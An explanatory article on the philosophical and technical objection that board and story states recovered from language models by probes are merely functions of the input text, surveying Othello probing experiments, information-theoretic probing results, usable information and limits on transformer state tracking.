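# The objection that world states recovered from language models are merely functions of the input

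## Language models, probes and states fixed by the text

A language model is a program that predicts text. In its basic training it receives only strings of symbols. Researchers have found that numbers inside such models track the situation that a text records or describes at a given point, such as the position on a game board after a list of moves, or the contents of a chest after a few sentences of a story. This situation is called the *world state*. Some readers concluded that text alone can teach a model about a world. The objection is that a list of moves already determines the position on the board, so any good predictor of moves would contain a representation of that position, and finding it shows only that the model is skilled with text. Defenders of the finding mainly reply that working out the state is an achievement even if the text determines it, and that keeping track of what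 a text has established is part of understanding its meaning.

### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. After "so long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transcript of a board game, each move can be one token.

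During training, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the right token more likely. Commercial assistants are then trained further on example answers, human preferences and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Most of the experiments discussed below test the effects of text prediction alone.

The network computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, for every token at every layer as it turns incoming tokens into output probabilities. These vectors are the model's internal activity. The small Othello model trained for *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) has eight layers, and each produces 512 numbers per move. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance.

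### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of training on text alone can teach a model what language means. They define *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding is recovering i from e. A further relation, C, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part that stays constant across occasions of use. They argue that a learner that sees only the expressions has too little information to recover either relation.

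Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and joined by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies well. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes smoothly. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because A reads meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot connect "bear" or "stick" with anything, so it cannot help.

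A less famous example from the same paper is closer to the board-game experiments. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They think the request is plainly unfair because the code alone contains no information on how to execute it. They use this to argue that the model hasn't learned the meaning of Java, since a system that had would know how to run the program.

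Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems trained purely to predict strings, so good advice about bears from a modern assistant, which has had other training, would not refute it. They accept that other signals can supply some grounding. For example, a learner equipped to interpret unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs, would already have more than form. Testing the claim therefore requires a model known to have been trained only on form, and a way to examine its internal states.

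### Othello, and why its moves fix the board

Black and White play Othello on a board of eight columns, A to H, and eight rows, 1 to 8, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place a disc so that it traps one or more opposing discs in an unbroken straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. Lines may run along a row, a column or a diagonal. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

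In the arrangement that Li, Hopkins and colleagues use, Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Black has four possible openings, C5, D6, E3 and F4. If Black plays C5, the white disc on D5 flips because it now lies between black discs on C5 and E5. Black then holds C5, D5, E5 and D4, and White has only E4. White's reply has to trap a black disc between the new disc and E4, which is possible from only three squares.

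| White plays | Disc that flips | Black then holds | White then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | D4 | C5, D5, E5 | C4, D4, E4 |
| C6 | D5 | C5, D4, E5 | C6, D5, E4 |
| E6 | E5 | C5, D4, D5 | E6, E5, E4 |

The transcript "C5, C4" therefore leads to exactly one position. The same holds for a transcript of any length, because the rules leave no choice once a player has named a square. A player must flip every disc that the move traps. If players could choose which trapped discs to flip, the same list of moves could lead to different positions. Players must pass when they have no legal move and cannot pass otherwise, so a reader can work out whose turn it is even though the transcript lists only squares.

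Let s₀ be the starting position, xₜ the t-th move and U the update rule, which turns a state and a new token into the next state. The state after t moves is then sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). Applying U repeatedly from s₀ gives exactly one board for each legal transcript, though different orders of play can lead to the same board.

The board state depends on the starting position and the rules as much as on the tokens. The Federation's sample game begins from the mirror image of the arrangement above, so Black may open on C4 but not on C5. In chess, as in Othello, a sequence of moves defines the board exactly, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, relies on this.

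### Probes

To test whether a model's internal activity carries the board, researchers train a second, much smaller program called a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. For Othello, researchers collect the model's vectors after many partial games, label each vector with the true board, train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. The language model does not change and is not given the labels.

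A probe can be linear or nonlinear. Let h be the vector at some layer after the latest move. A linear probe for square D5 computes three weighted sums of the numbers in h, one each for "black", "white" and "empty", and turns them into probabilities, softmax(Wh), where W holds the weights. A nonlinear probe, softmax(W₁ReLU(W₂h)), first computes a set of weighted sums and replaces the negative ones with zero, then takes weighted sums of the results. This lets it respond to combinations of conditions that no single weighted sum captures.

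In Othello, a square outside the centre holds a disc if its token has occurred anywhere in the transcript, and a weighted sum over the moves is enough to detect that. The disc's colour is harder to detect because it depends on every later capture along every line through the square, and therefore on how the moves combine. If a linear probe can read the colour from h, most of the combining has already happened inside the model.

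If only a nonlinear probe can recover the board from a model's internal activity, the probe may be computing the board itself. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* raises this worry about the first Othello results. The internal activity might be a compressed copy of the moves, from which a strong enough probe learns to calculate the board. A theorem about transformers, the network design behind today's language models, makes the worry hard to dismiss. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard assumptions about initialisation and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at their last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. A vector that identifies the whole transcript also determines everything the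 transcript determines, including the board. The board would therefore be recoverable in principle even from a model that only stored the moves.

A probe can usefully measure *ease of extraction*, meaning how readily a limited reader, such as a linear probe, can obtain a property from a representation. Researchers usually check this by training the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. The untrained network also retains some trace of the moves, so the difference in probe accuracy between the two networks is more informative than the raw accuracy.

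### Interventions

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) illustrates the difference with a crow outside a window that can't see the board but hears two friends call out their Othello moves. After many games, the crow starts calling out legal moves itself. One of the friends then finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in the current position. This corresponds to a successful probe. During the next game, the other friend rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the rearranged position. It then seems fair to conclude that the crow relies on the seeds.

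Rearranging the seeds corresponds to intervening on the model, which means deliberately changing its internal activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. The simplest kind of intervention is activation patching, which course slides from Wellesley College define as replacing chosen activations with another vector and checking the prediction. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used the probe to guide their edits. They changed h in small steps, h ← h − α ∂L/∂h, where L measures how far the probe's output is from the target board and α is the step size. They stopped when the probe's output was a board with one square changed. They repeated the edit at the later layers, which would otherwise draw on unedited information and partly undo the change.

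After Black opens with C5, for example, White may play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose a researcher edits the model's activity so that the probe reads D5 as white again, and changes nothing else. On the altered board, C6 is illegal because there is no longer a black disc between it and E4. C4 and E6 remain legal, and B5, D3 and F5 become legal. If the model's predictions change from the old set of moves to the new one, the activity that the probe reads has a causal role in the prediction. The model cannot have learned the new set from a game that reached the altered board, because Black's first move always flips a disc and so that board cannot arise in play. In the Othello experiments, the predictions largely followed edits of this kind.

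### Why a recovered state looked like evidence

Bender and Koller knew that probes had found grammatical structure and word similarity inside language models, and they accepted that form alone could teach such things. A board position seemed different, because it is not a grammatical property of the transcript and the training data contain no boards. Finding the position requires carrying out the moves, which is very close to what Bender and Koller meant to rule out with their Java example. They had also said that communicative intents can concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems, so being artificial does not obviously disqualify a board game.

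Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, had already presented their work on short texts as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. In their leading example, a chest holds only a key, and the text continues, "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, though no sentence states this, and they looked for that consequence in the model's vectors. After the Othello paper, some commentators made stronger claims. DeepLearning.AI's *Does AI understand the world* presented the result as showing that the network had built a world model and was doing more than mimicking the statistics of its training data.

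This inference has a gap that does not depend on the objection. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that correspondences between structures are everywhere, so finding one between a model's vectors and some part of the world does not make the vectors a representation of it. On the account Williams examines, the system must also exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. Unlike probes alone, interventions provide part of the evidence needed to show this.

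### Two claims in one phrase

Nobody disputes that an Othello position is a function of the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues say so, and add that a program to compute the position is easy to write. But "it's just a function of the input" can be a remark about the state or about the model.

Calling a world state a function of the input can mean that the state is *fixed by the input*, so that the preceding tokens and the stated rules allow only one state. This is a fact about the game or the story, and it would be true if no model existed. It can also mean that the model's representation of the state is *computed from the input*, so that the model produces its internal activity from the tokens alone. That is true of any deterministic model on any text. Nikolaou and colleagues note that a transformer's vector at a given position depends only on the current token and the ones before it. Random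 sampling of the output doesn't change this, because the sampled token joins the string from which the model computes its next vectors.

The datasets that Li, Nye and Andreas used show that a model's vectors can be a function of the text even when the text does not fix the state of the world. In Alchemy, each text begins by stating what every beaker contains and continues with instructions to drain, pour or mix. The contents after each step follow from the text, just as the board in Othello follows from the moves. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player explores rooms, and the text so far may not determine every fact about the game. For example, the player may have found an old key and seen a door before the text establishes whether the key fits. The model's vectors at that point are still computed from the tokens, exactly as in Othello. They might even represent the key as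 likely to fit, if keys in the training games usually open nearby doors. But the text is compatible with both answers, so it does not fix whether the key fits.

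## The case that recovering a fixed state is only form modelling

In Othello, the moves and the rules leave only one possible board, and the objection builds on that fact. In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The preceding tokens, together with the rules, fix the world state.
2. A good predictor must encode whatever fixes the next token, or the range of tokens that can come next. In a game, this includes the world state.
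3. Encoding what the tokens fix is modelling a regularity of form.
4. So recovering the world state from a good predictor's internal activity shows nothing about whether the model has learned meaning.

No published source appears to give the whole argument, so this version is a reconstruction. Several authors have stated parts of it, often to answer them.

### Why the premises look plausible

Premise 1 is hard to dispute for board games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which uses the Othello network as a test case, adds that, besides the update rule, a reader needs a convention that assigns each token to a square.

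The case for premise 2 starts from the fact that, later in a game, whether a single move is legal can depend on discs across the board. If a network picks out the legal moves in millions of different games, something inside it must vary as the board varies. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, attribute a general version of this point to a sceptic, on which any model that learns to predict the output of a complex process will use some internal variables to do so, and efficient compression makes those variables correlate with the ones that produced the data. Their example is a feature inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. The sceptic says this correlation was bound to arise and doesn't make the feature *about* the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz think interventions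 answer much of this worry, because the model began describing itself as the bridge when researchers amplified the feature.

Bracket counting illustrates premise 3. A model that predicts computer code has to keep track of how many brackets are open, or it will close them in the wrong places. The string fixes the count, and a probe could presumably find it. Nobody would take this as evidence that the model knows what the program is for, because the count is a fact about the string. On the objector's view, tracking an Othello board is a much harder version of the same task, with 64 tallies that affect one another, but the board's state is still a fact about the string. Bender and Koller had already accepted that a model can learn grammatical structure from form, and the objector treats the board as another structure of that sort.

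The conclusion concerns evidence. It does not say that the model lacks understanding. If a model with nothing but skill at form would contain the board, and a model that understood the game would contain it too, finding the board cannot favour one hypothesis over the other. In terms of probability:

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding | understanding) / P(finding | form only)

If the premises are right, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is the ratio. The odds stay where they were.

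Premise 3 does not come from Bender and Koller, although the objection often sounds like theirs. They used the execution of Java programs as an example of what form alone cannot teach. But a Java program and its input, together with the rules of Java, fix the program's output just as moves fix a board, so under premise 3, working out that output would only be modelling form. Anyone who makes the objection therefore needs a narrower idea of meaning than Bender and Koller had.

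### The data-processing inequality

Premise 2 is a claim about what good prediction requires, and it could be false. Information theory seems to make the premise unnecessary, because some information-theoretic results hold for a network regardless of how well it predicts.

The entropy of a variable T measures uncertainty about it, H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), in bits. The mutual information between T and some data X is the amount by which learning X reduces that uncertainty:

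I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X)

The data-processing inequality states that for any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

In words, processing data can preserve or destroy information about T, but it cannot add any.

Suppose that Black picks one of the four Othello openings at random, and let T be the colour of the disc on D5 afterwards. C5 and D6 turn the disc black, while E3 and F4 leave it white, so the entropy H(T) is one bit. The opening token determines the colour, so it carries the whole bit. A program that keeps only the column letter preserves that bit, because the openings in columns C and D turn the disc black and those in E and F leave it white. A program that keeps only whether the row number is odd or even loses it, because the two odd openings, C5 and E3, leave D5 in different colours, and so do the two even ones, D6 and F4. No program whose only input is the token can output more than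 one bit of information about T.

A language model's vectors are also a function of the tokens. Any information they contain about the board was therefore already available in the transcript to a reader who knew the rules. The inequality alone does not determine how much information the vectors have lost.

### Why the vectors contain no less than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, closed that gap for BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector computed from the whole sentence. They were interested in grammatical properties. For instance, "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". Their Theorem 1 is that BERT's vectors for a sentence S cannot provide more information about such a property T than S does. The proof uses the inequality twice, once to go from the sentence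 to the vectors and once to go back:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same quantity, so every term between them must equal it too. The vectors therefore carry exactly as much information about T as the sentence does.

The return step needs an inverse, BERT⁻¹, which exists only if no two sentences produce the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues assume something slightly stronger, that every word in every sentence gets a unique vector. Without such an assumption, a network that gave every sentence the same vector would satisfy the inequality while carrying no information. They call the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many points for their vectors, and vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution would coincide with probability zero. This shows that every sentence could have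 its own vectors, but it doesn't prove that a trained network keeps them apart, because its vectors are not random draws. Pimentel and colleagues also set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Pimentel and colleagues describe their theorem as cynical. On their measure, it makes no sense to search a model's vectors for syntax, because the answer is known in advance, and a perfect probe teaches researchers about language and nothing about the representations. Replacing "syntax" with "the board" gives a formal version of the objection, in which a perfect probe that recovers the board teaches researchers about Othello and nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues did not draw this conclusion. They wrote about grammar, made no claim about meaning, and allowed that a model might improve ease of extraction, which they urged other researchers to define. In *A Bayesian Framework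 for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell later called the result unintuitive and proposed a measure that accounts for limited data.

The theorem describes a perfect probe, and real probes can fall far short of that. In the 2020 paper's part-of-speech tests, the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages than the estimate for simple word vectors that ignore context. The inequality rules out a real deficit of that kind, and the authors attribute the lower estimates to training probes on finite data.

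### From the vectors back to the exact text

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the uniqueness assumption for a different family of models, causal decoder-only transformers, which include GPT models. Their theorem covers the Othello network, a GPT variant, but not BERT.

The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the network's weights θ:

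h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

With standard smooth components, h is real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights at which the two vectors differ, so h is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore produce a collision with probability zero. This remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, because a step can stretch and bend the space of weights but does not squash a region with volume onto the measure-zero set where collisions occur. A person could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

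Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on the tokens found so far plus a candidate for the next one, trying candidates until the resulting vector matches the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. A tenth of the prompts were random strings, so the method does not rely on the text making sense. SIPIT uses the vectors at every position in a layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone would be enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for recovering text from it to later work.

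This makes the objection concrete. Someone can recover the board from a network of this kind by running SIPIT to get the moves and then replaying them under the rules. Othello has 60 playable squares and at most 60 moves, so the search needs at most 60 × 60 = 3,600 trials. The procedure would work as well on an untrained network with random weights as on one that predicts perfectly. All the knowledge of Othello is in the replay step, which doesn't involve the network.

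In symbols, if B is the board and X the transcript, the rules make H(B | X) zero. Because f loses nothing,

I(B; f(X)) = I(B; X) = H(B)

The same reasoning applies to everything else that a text determines, such as the contents of a chest after several sentences or the sum of the row numbers of all the moves in a game. Nobody would say that an untrained network had added up the row numbers.

The theorem supports less of the objection than it first seems to, because "encode" in premise 2 is ambiguous. If it means that the vector determines the state, premise 2 is true of almost any transformer of this type, however well it predicts. If it means that the network holds the state in a form its later layers can use, the theorem does not establish premise 2, which then needs a separate argument about what good prediction requires. The mathematics shows that recovery by an unlimited reader is worthless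 as evidence about what a network has learned. Whether recovery by a linear probe is also worthless depends on how easily the state can be extracted, which mutual information does not measure.

### The nearest published relatives

The closest reply to the Othello study is a January 2023 LessWrong post by the user gjm, *Large language models learn to represent the world*. It presents the argument that, in most positions, a list of the legal moves is enough to work out most of the board. Anything that can find the legal moves will then have internal states from which much of the board can be rebuilt, and a probe may be doing no more than that. An intervention would amount to changing the list of legal moves, so the predictions would naturally change to match. The study would then add little to the fact that the network makes legal moves. gjm did not endorse this argument but said they could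 not refute it. In a later review of the post, they called the Othello paper good evidence that such networks can do more than push symbols around.

This argument starts from the network's output, whereas the reconstruction above starts from its input. It also recovers only part of the board. White has the same three legal moves (C4, C6 and E6) whether Black plays C5 or D6, but Black's new disc is on a different square. A reader could still distinguish the two games from the exact probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extended the injectivity result from a model's vectors to its output probabilities, which almost surely differ for different inputs. The difference might be many decimal places down, so this again shows only what an unlimited reader could do.

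Other authors have asked whether the probe, rather than the model, computes the state. Melanie Mitchell worried that a nonlinear probe might compute the board from a compressed transcript. Later experiments with linear probes changed her mind on that point, and she reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the results and failed. She still thinks the evidence for abstract world models in language models is weak. Jin and Rinard (2023) raised a similar possibility about their own work in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, and a probe recovered intermediate positions that the training text never shows. They suggested that the model might have stored only a syntactic record of the grids and the program, which the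 probe learned to interpret. They tested this explanation by training probes on altered rules, and rejected it.

Three of the researchers behind the Othello study have since conceded much of the principle. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) write that if the input data already contain a model of the world, we learn nothing about what the network has done by finding one inside it. One of their examples comes from dynamical systems. Suppose that describing a system fully takes n numbers, but a network sees only one measurement at each step. By a theorem of Floris Takens, any 2n + 1 successive measurements already contain a smoothly distorted copy of the full state, under mild conditions. For a system described by two numbers, five measurements are enough. A researcher who found such a copy inside a network trained to predict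 the next measurement might be impressed, although the network could have produced it by copying its last five inputs.

The remedy that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose is much weaker than premise 3. They call a world model *learned* only if no function as simple as the probe can obtain it from the input. They call it *emergent* only if no such function can obtain it from the output, since a task that asks for the state almost forces a network to represent it. These tests discount states that are easy to read off the text, but not every state that the text fixes. For example, a linear probe that finds the colours of Othello discs can pass the test for learning, because no weighted sum over the moves gives the colours in general.

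Murray Shanahan reached a conclusion similar to the objection's, but on different grounds. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argues that whatever emerges inside a language model, the model has no access to an external reality to measure its words against. This argument would apply equally to a state the text leaves open, so it does not depend on premise 1. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he adds that readers have more than once misread the earlier paper as reductionist.

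### Where the disputes fall

| Part of the argument | What is in dispute |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: the tokens and rules fix the state | Whether the rules belong to the input at all; what to say about facts that a text leaves open, or that only a whole corpus reflects, such as the positions of cities |
| Premise 2: a good predictor must encode the state | Whether a model can predict well without it; what researchers found inside models trained on Othello and chess |
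| Premise 3: encoding what the tokens fix is modelling form | Whether computing the state is an achievement in its own right; whether a board game has a world beyond its moves |
| The step to the conclusion about meaning | Whether keeping track of what a text has established is already part of understanding it; whether the same step would count against perception, which also works from signals |

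## The case that computing the state is an achievement

The first main reply to the objection is that having the moves of an Othello game is not the same as having the board, even though the moves determine it. An unlimited reader could recover everything a text determines, but real readers are limited and have to work the board out. If a network has done that work, its internal activity will differ in a testable way from a copy of the moves.

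### Exclusive-or, and four games of Othello

The exclusive-or of two bits, x₁ and x₂, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The bits determine the answer, but no linear classifier gets all four cases right. Such a classifier multiplies the bits by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and answers 1 if the total is above zero. To get (1, 0) and (0, 1) right, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To get (0, 0) and (1, 1) right, it needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both hold, so the best it can do is three out of four. But if an earlier stage computes the product x₁x₂, a linear classifier that also receives the product can get every case right, because the exclusive-or equals the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

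The same pattern appears in Othello after four moves. Black opens with C5 and White replies with C4, which leaves Black on C5, D5 and E5 and White on C4, D4 and E4. Black can now play C3 or E3, and after either move White can play C6 or E6.

| Black's second move | White's second move | Disc that White flips | D5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | C6 | D5 | white |
| C3 | E6 | E5 | black |
| E3 | C6 | C5 | black |
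| E3 | E6 | D5 | white |

Black's C3 leaves White with a single disc, on E4, and White's C6 then traps D5 against it. Black's E3 leaves White with a single disc, on C4, and White's E6 then traps D5. So D5 ends up white exactly when the last two moves share a column.

No weighted sum over the moves can detect this, even with a separate weight for each move at each turn. Together, the first and fourth games contain the same moves at the same turns as the second and third. Each pair's totals therefore add up to the same number, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. A weighted sum can still show whether C6 is occupied. The example rules out a linear probe on the moves that is always right about colour, but not one that is usually right, so researchers still have to measure how much better a probe does on the network's vectors than on the moves.

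### Information that a limited reader can use

Shannon's measure cannot register any of this, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that drops the assumption. They begin by choosing a predictive family V, which is the set of prediction methods that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X is the average surprise of the best method in the family:

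H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

The usable information is the drop in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, which a reader may only approach.)

If the four games are equally likely and Y is the colour of D5, the moves carry one bit of Shannon information about Y. They carry zero usable bits for a linear probe, because its best prediction from the moves is a probability of one half for each colour in every game. If a network computes the colour and stores it as a single number, the same kind of probe can recover the whole bit from that number.

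Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about an enemy's plans, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. They conclude that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that processing makes existing information more usable but adds none, so the inequality holds. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and usable information is a different quantity.

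*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional version, which measures how much a limited reader can get from a representation beyond what it can already get from another variable. For Othello, the other variable would be the list of moves. A high value would mean that the board is easier for such a reader to recover from the network's vectors than from the list of moves, which is the claim in this reply to the objection.

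The result depends on the choice of V, which an objector may call arbitrary. But linear readers are worth taking seriously because each later layer of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the (rescaled) vectors it receives. If a linear probe can read a property, the rest of the network can therefore use it almost immediately. Pimentel and colleagues, whose theorem implies that perfect probes are uninformative, allow that simple probes may show whether information is arranged so that it is easy to use later.

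### Control tasks and limited data

A probe with enough capacity can also learn a task for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early model that gives each word a vector computed from its sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can only do this by memorising each word's tag. They call the gap between accuracy on the two tasks *selectivity*.

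| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than twenty points higher on the meaningless one, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

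Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task doesn't resemble language well. It gives a word such as "love" the same tag in every sentence, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Preferring selective probes then favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random tags leave nothing in the representation for a probe to find. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on such a task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

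Pimentel and Cotterell limit the data instead of the reader. Their reader is a Bayesian agent that starts out ignorant of the task and updates its beliefs on N labelled examples. They then measure how much the representation reduces the agent's average surprise on new cases. This measure is zero at N = 0. With unlimited data it rises to Shannon's value if the agent can represent the true distribution, and otherwise to the usable information for that agent's family of beliefs. The faster the measure rises with N, the easier the information is to extract. The measure can also fall below zero. In tests on grammatical relations in English, the agent at first predicted worse with representations from BERT and similar models than without them, because it overfitted their long vectors.

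Two networks might both contain the whole board in principle, yet a probe might need a thousand labelled positions to recover it from one and millions to recover it from the other.

### Learned, emergent and causal

The criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg apply the same idea to world models. They set them out in a diagram with two routes from the world to a simplified model of it. In their example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room, and a camera α turns it into an image in the input space X. The early part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activity Z, and the later part, f₂, turns Z into motor commands Y. The model M is the robot's position on a floor plan. One route goes directly from W to M through a function φ that reduces the room to the plan. The other goes through the camera and the network, and ends with a probe g that reads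 the plan from Z. The network contains the model if both routes give the same result:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In Othello, W would be the game, α the recording of moves, M the board and g a probe. Both φ and g have to be simple, because otherwise any function of Z would count as a model of something.

In this notation, the test for a *learned* model is that no function h as simple as g satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)). The four games above prove that a linear probe passes if it reads disc colours correctly. The Takens example fails because choosing five successive measurements from the input is a linear operation. The comparison is less clear-cut when the input and the internal vectors differ greatly in length, since linear functions on them have very different numbers of weights. A suggested check for such cases, borrowed from Hewitt and Liang, is to replace f₁ with a random function into the same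 space and see whether a probe still succeeds.

The test for an *emergent* model applies the same condition to the output Y. In a network trained to label the mood of reviews, a representation of mood would fail this test. The four games do not show whether the Othello board passes, because the test concerns the predicted moves, not the past ones.

The model is *causal* if some varying aspect of the output depends on it. The authors' example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text; at one, it wrote positive text. The causality is partial because the mood of a review does not determine its next letter. A complete model would determine the whole output by itself, and the authors doubt that anyone will find one in a system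 like ChatGPT.

None of these criteria measures performance. The authors point out that a program could predict the tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and that calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Even a function as simple as exclusive-or would count as "learned" in this sense. Some states, by contrast, are so hard to compute that a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't track them over inputs of every length.

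*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) treats state tracking as the task of applying a list of updates and giving the result. With one light switch, the result depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. Tracking five balls through a list of swaps requires combining permutations, and their order matters.

Theorists classify such tasks by the circuits that can solve them. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking five balls is among the hardest problems in NC¹. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, no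 such transformer can track five balls through swap lists of every length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves a similar theorem for a broader class of update rules.

The list of swaps determines the final order. So do the vectors in the first layer, taken together, since there is one for each swap. Yet the network cannot produce the order when the list is long enough. The input and the network's own vectors can therefore both determine a state that the network cannot compute.

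Merrill and colleagues prove that tracking a chessboard is just as hard when each move gives only a starting square and a target square. Their proof uses a twelve-move sequence that swaps the pieces on a8 and c8 while the other side moves one piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Standard notation also names the piece that moves, which may make the task easier.

This limit concerns arbitrarily long inputs, so it does not rule out a network computing the board in Othello, where a game has at most 60 moves. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A network can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so eight updates need three rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to 440,000.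 *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) adds that the theorem behind the limit does not establish why a model makes errors on inputs of limited length, and that a model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, which takes extra computation.

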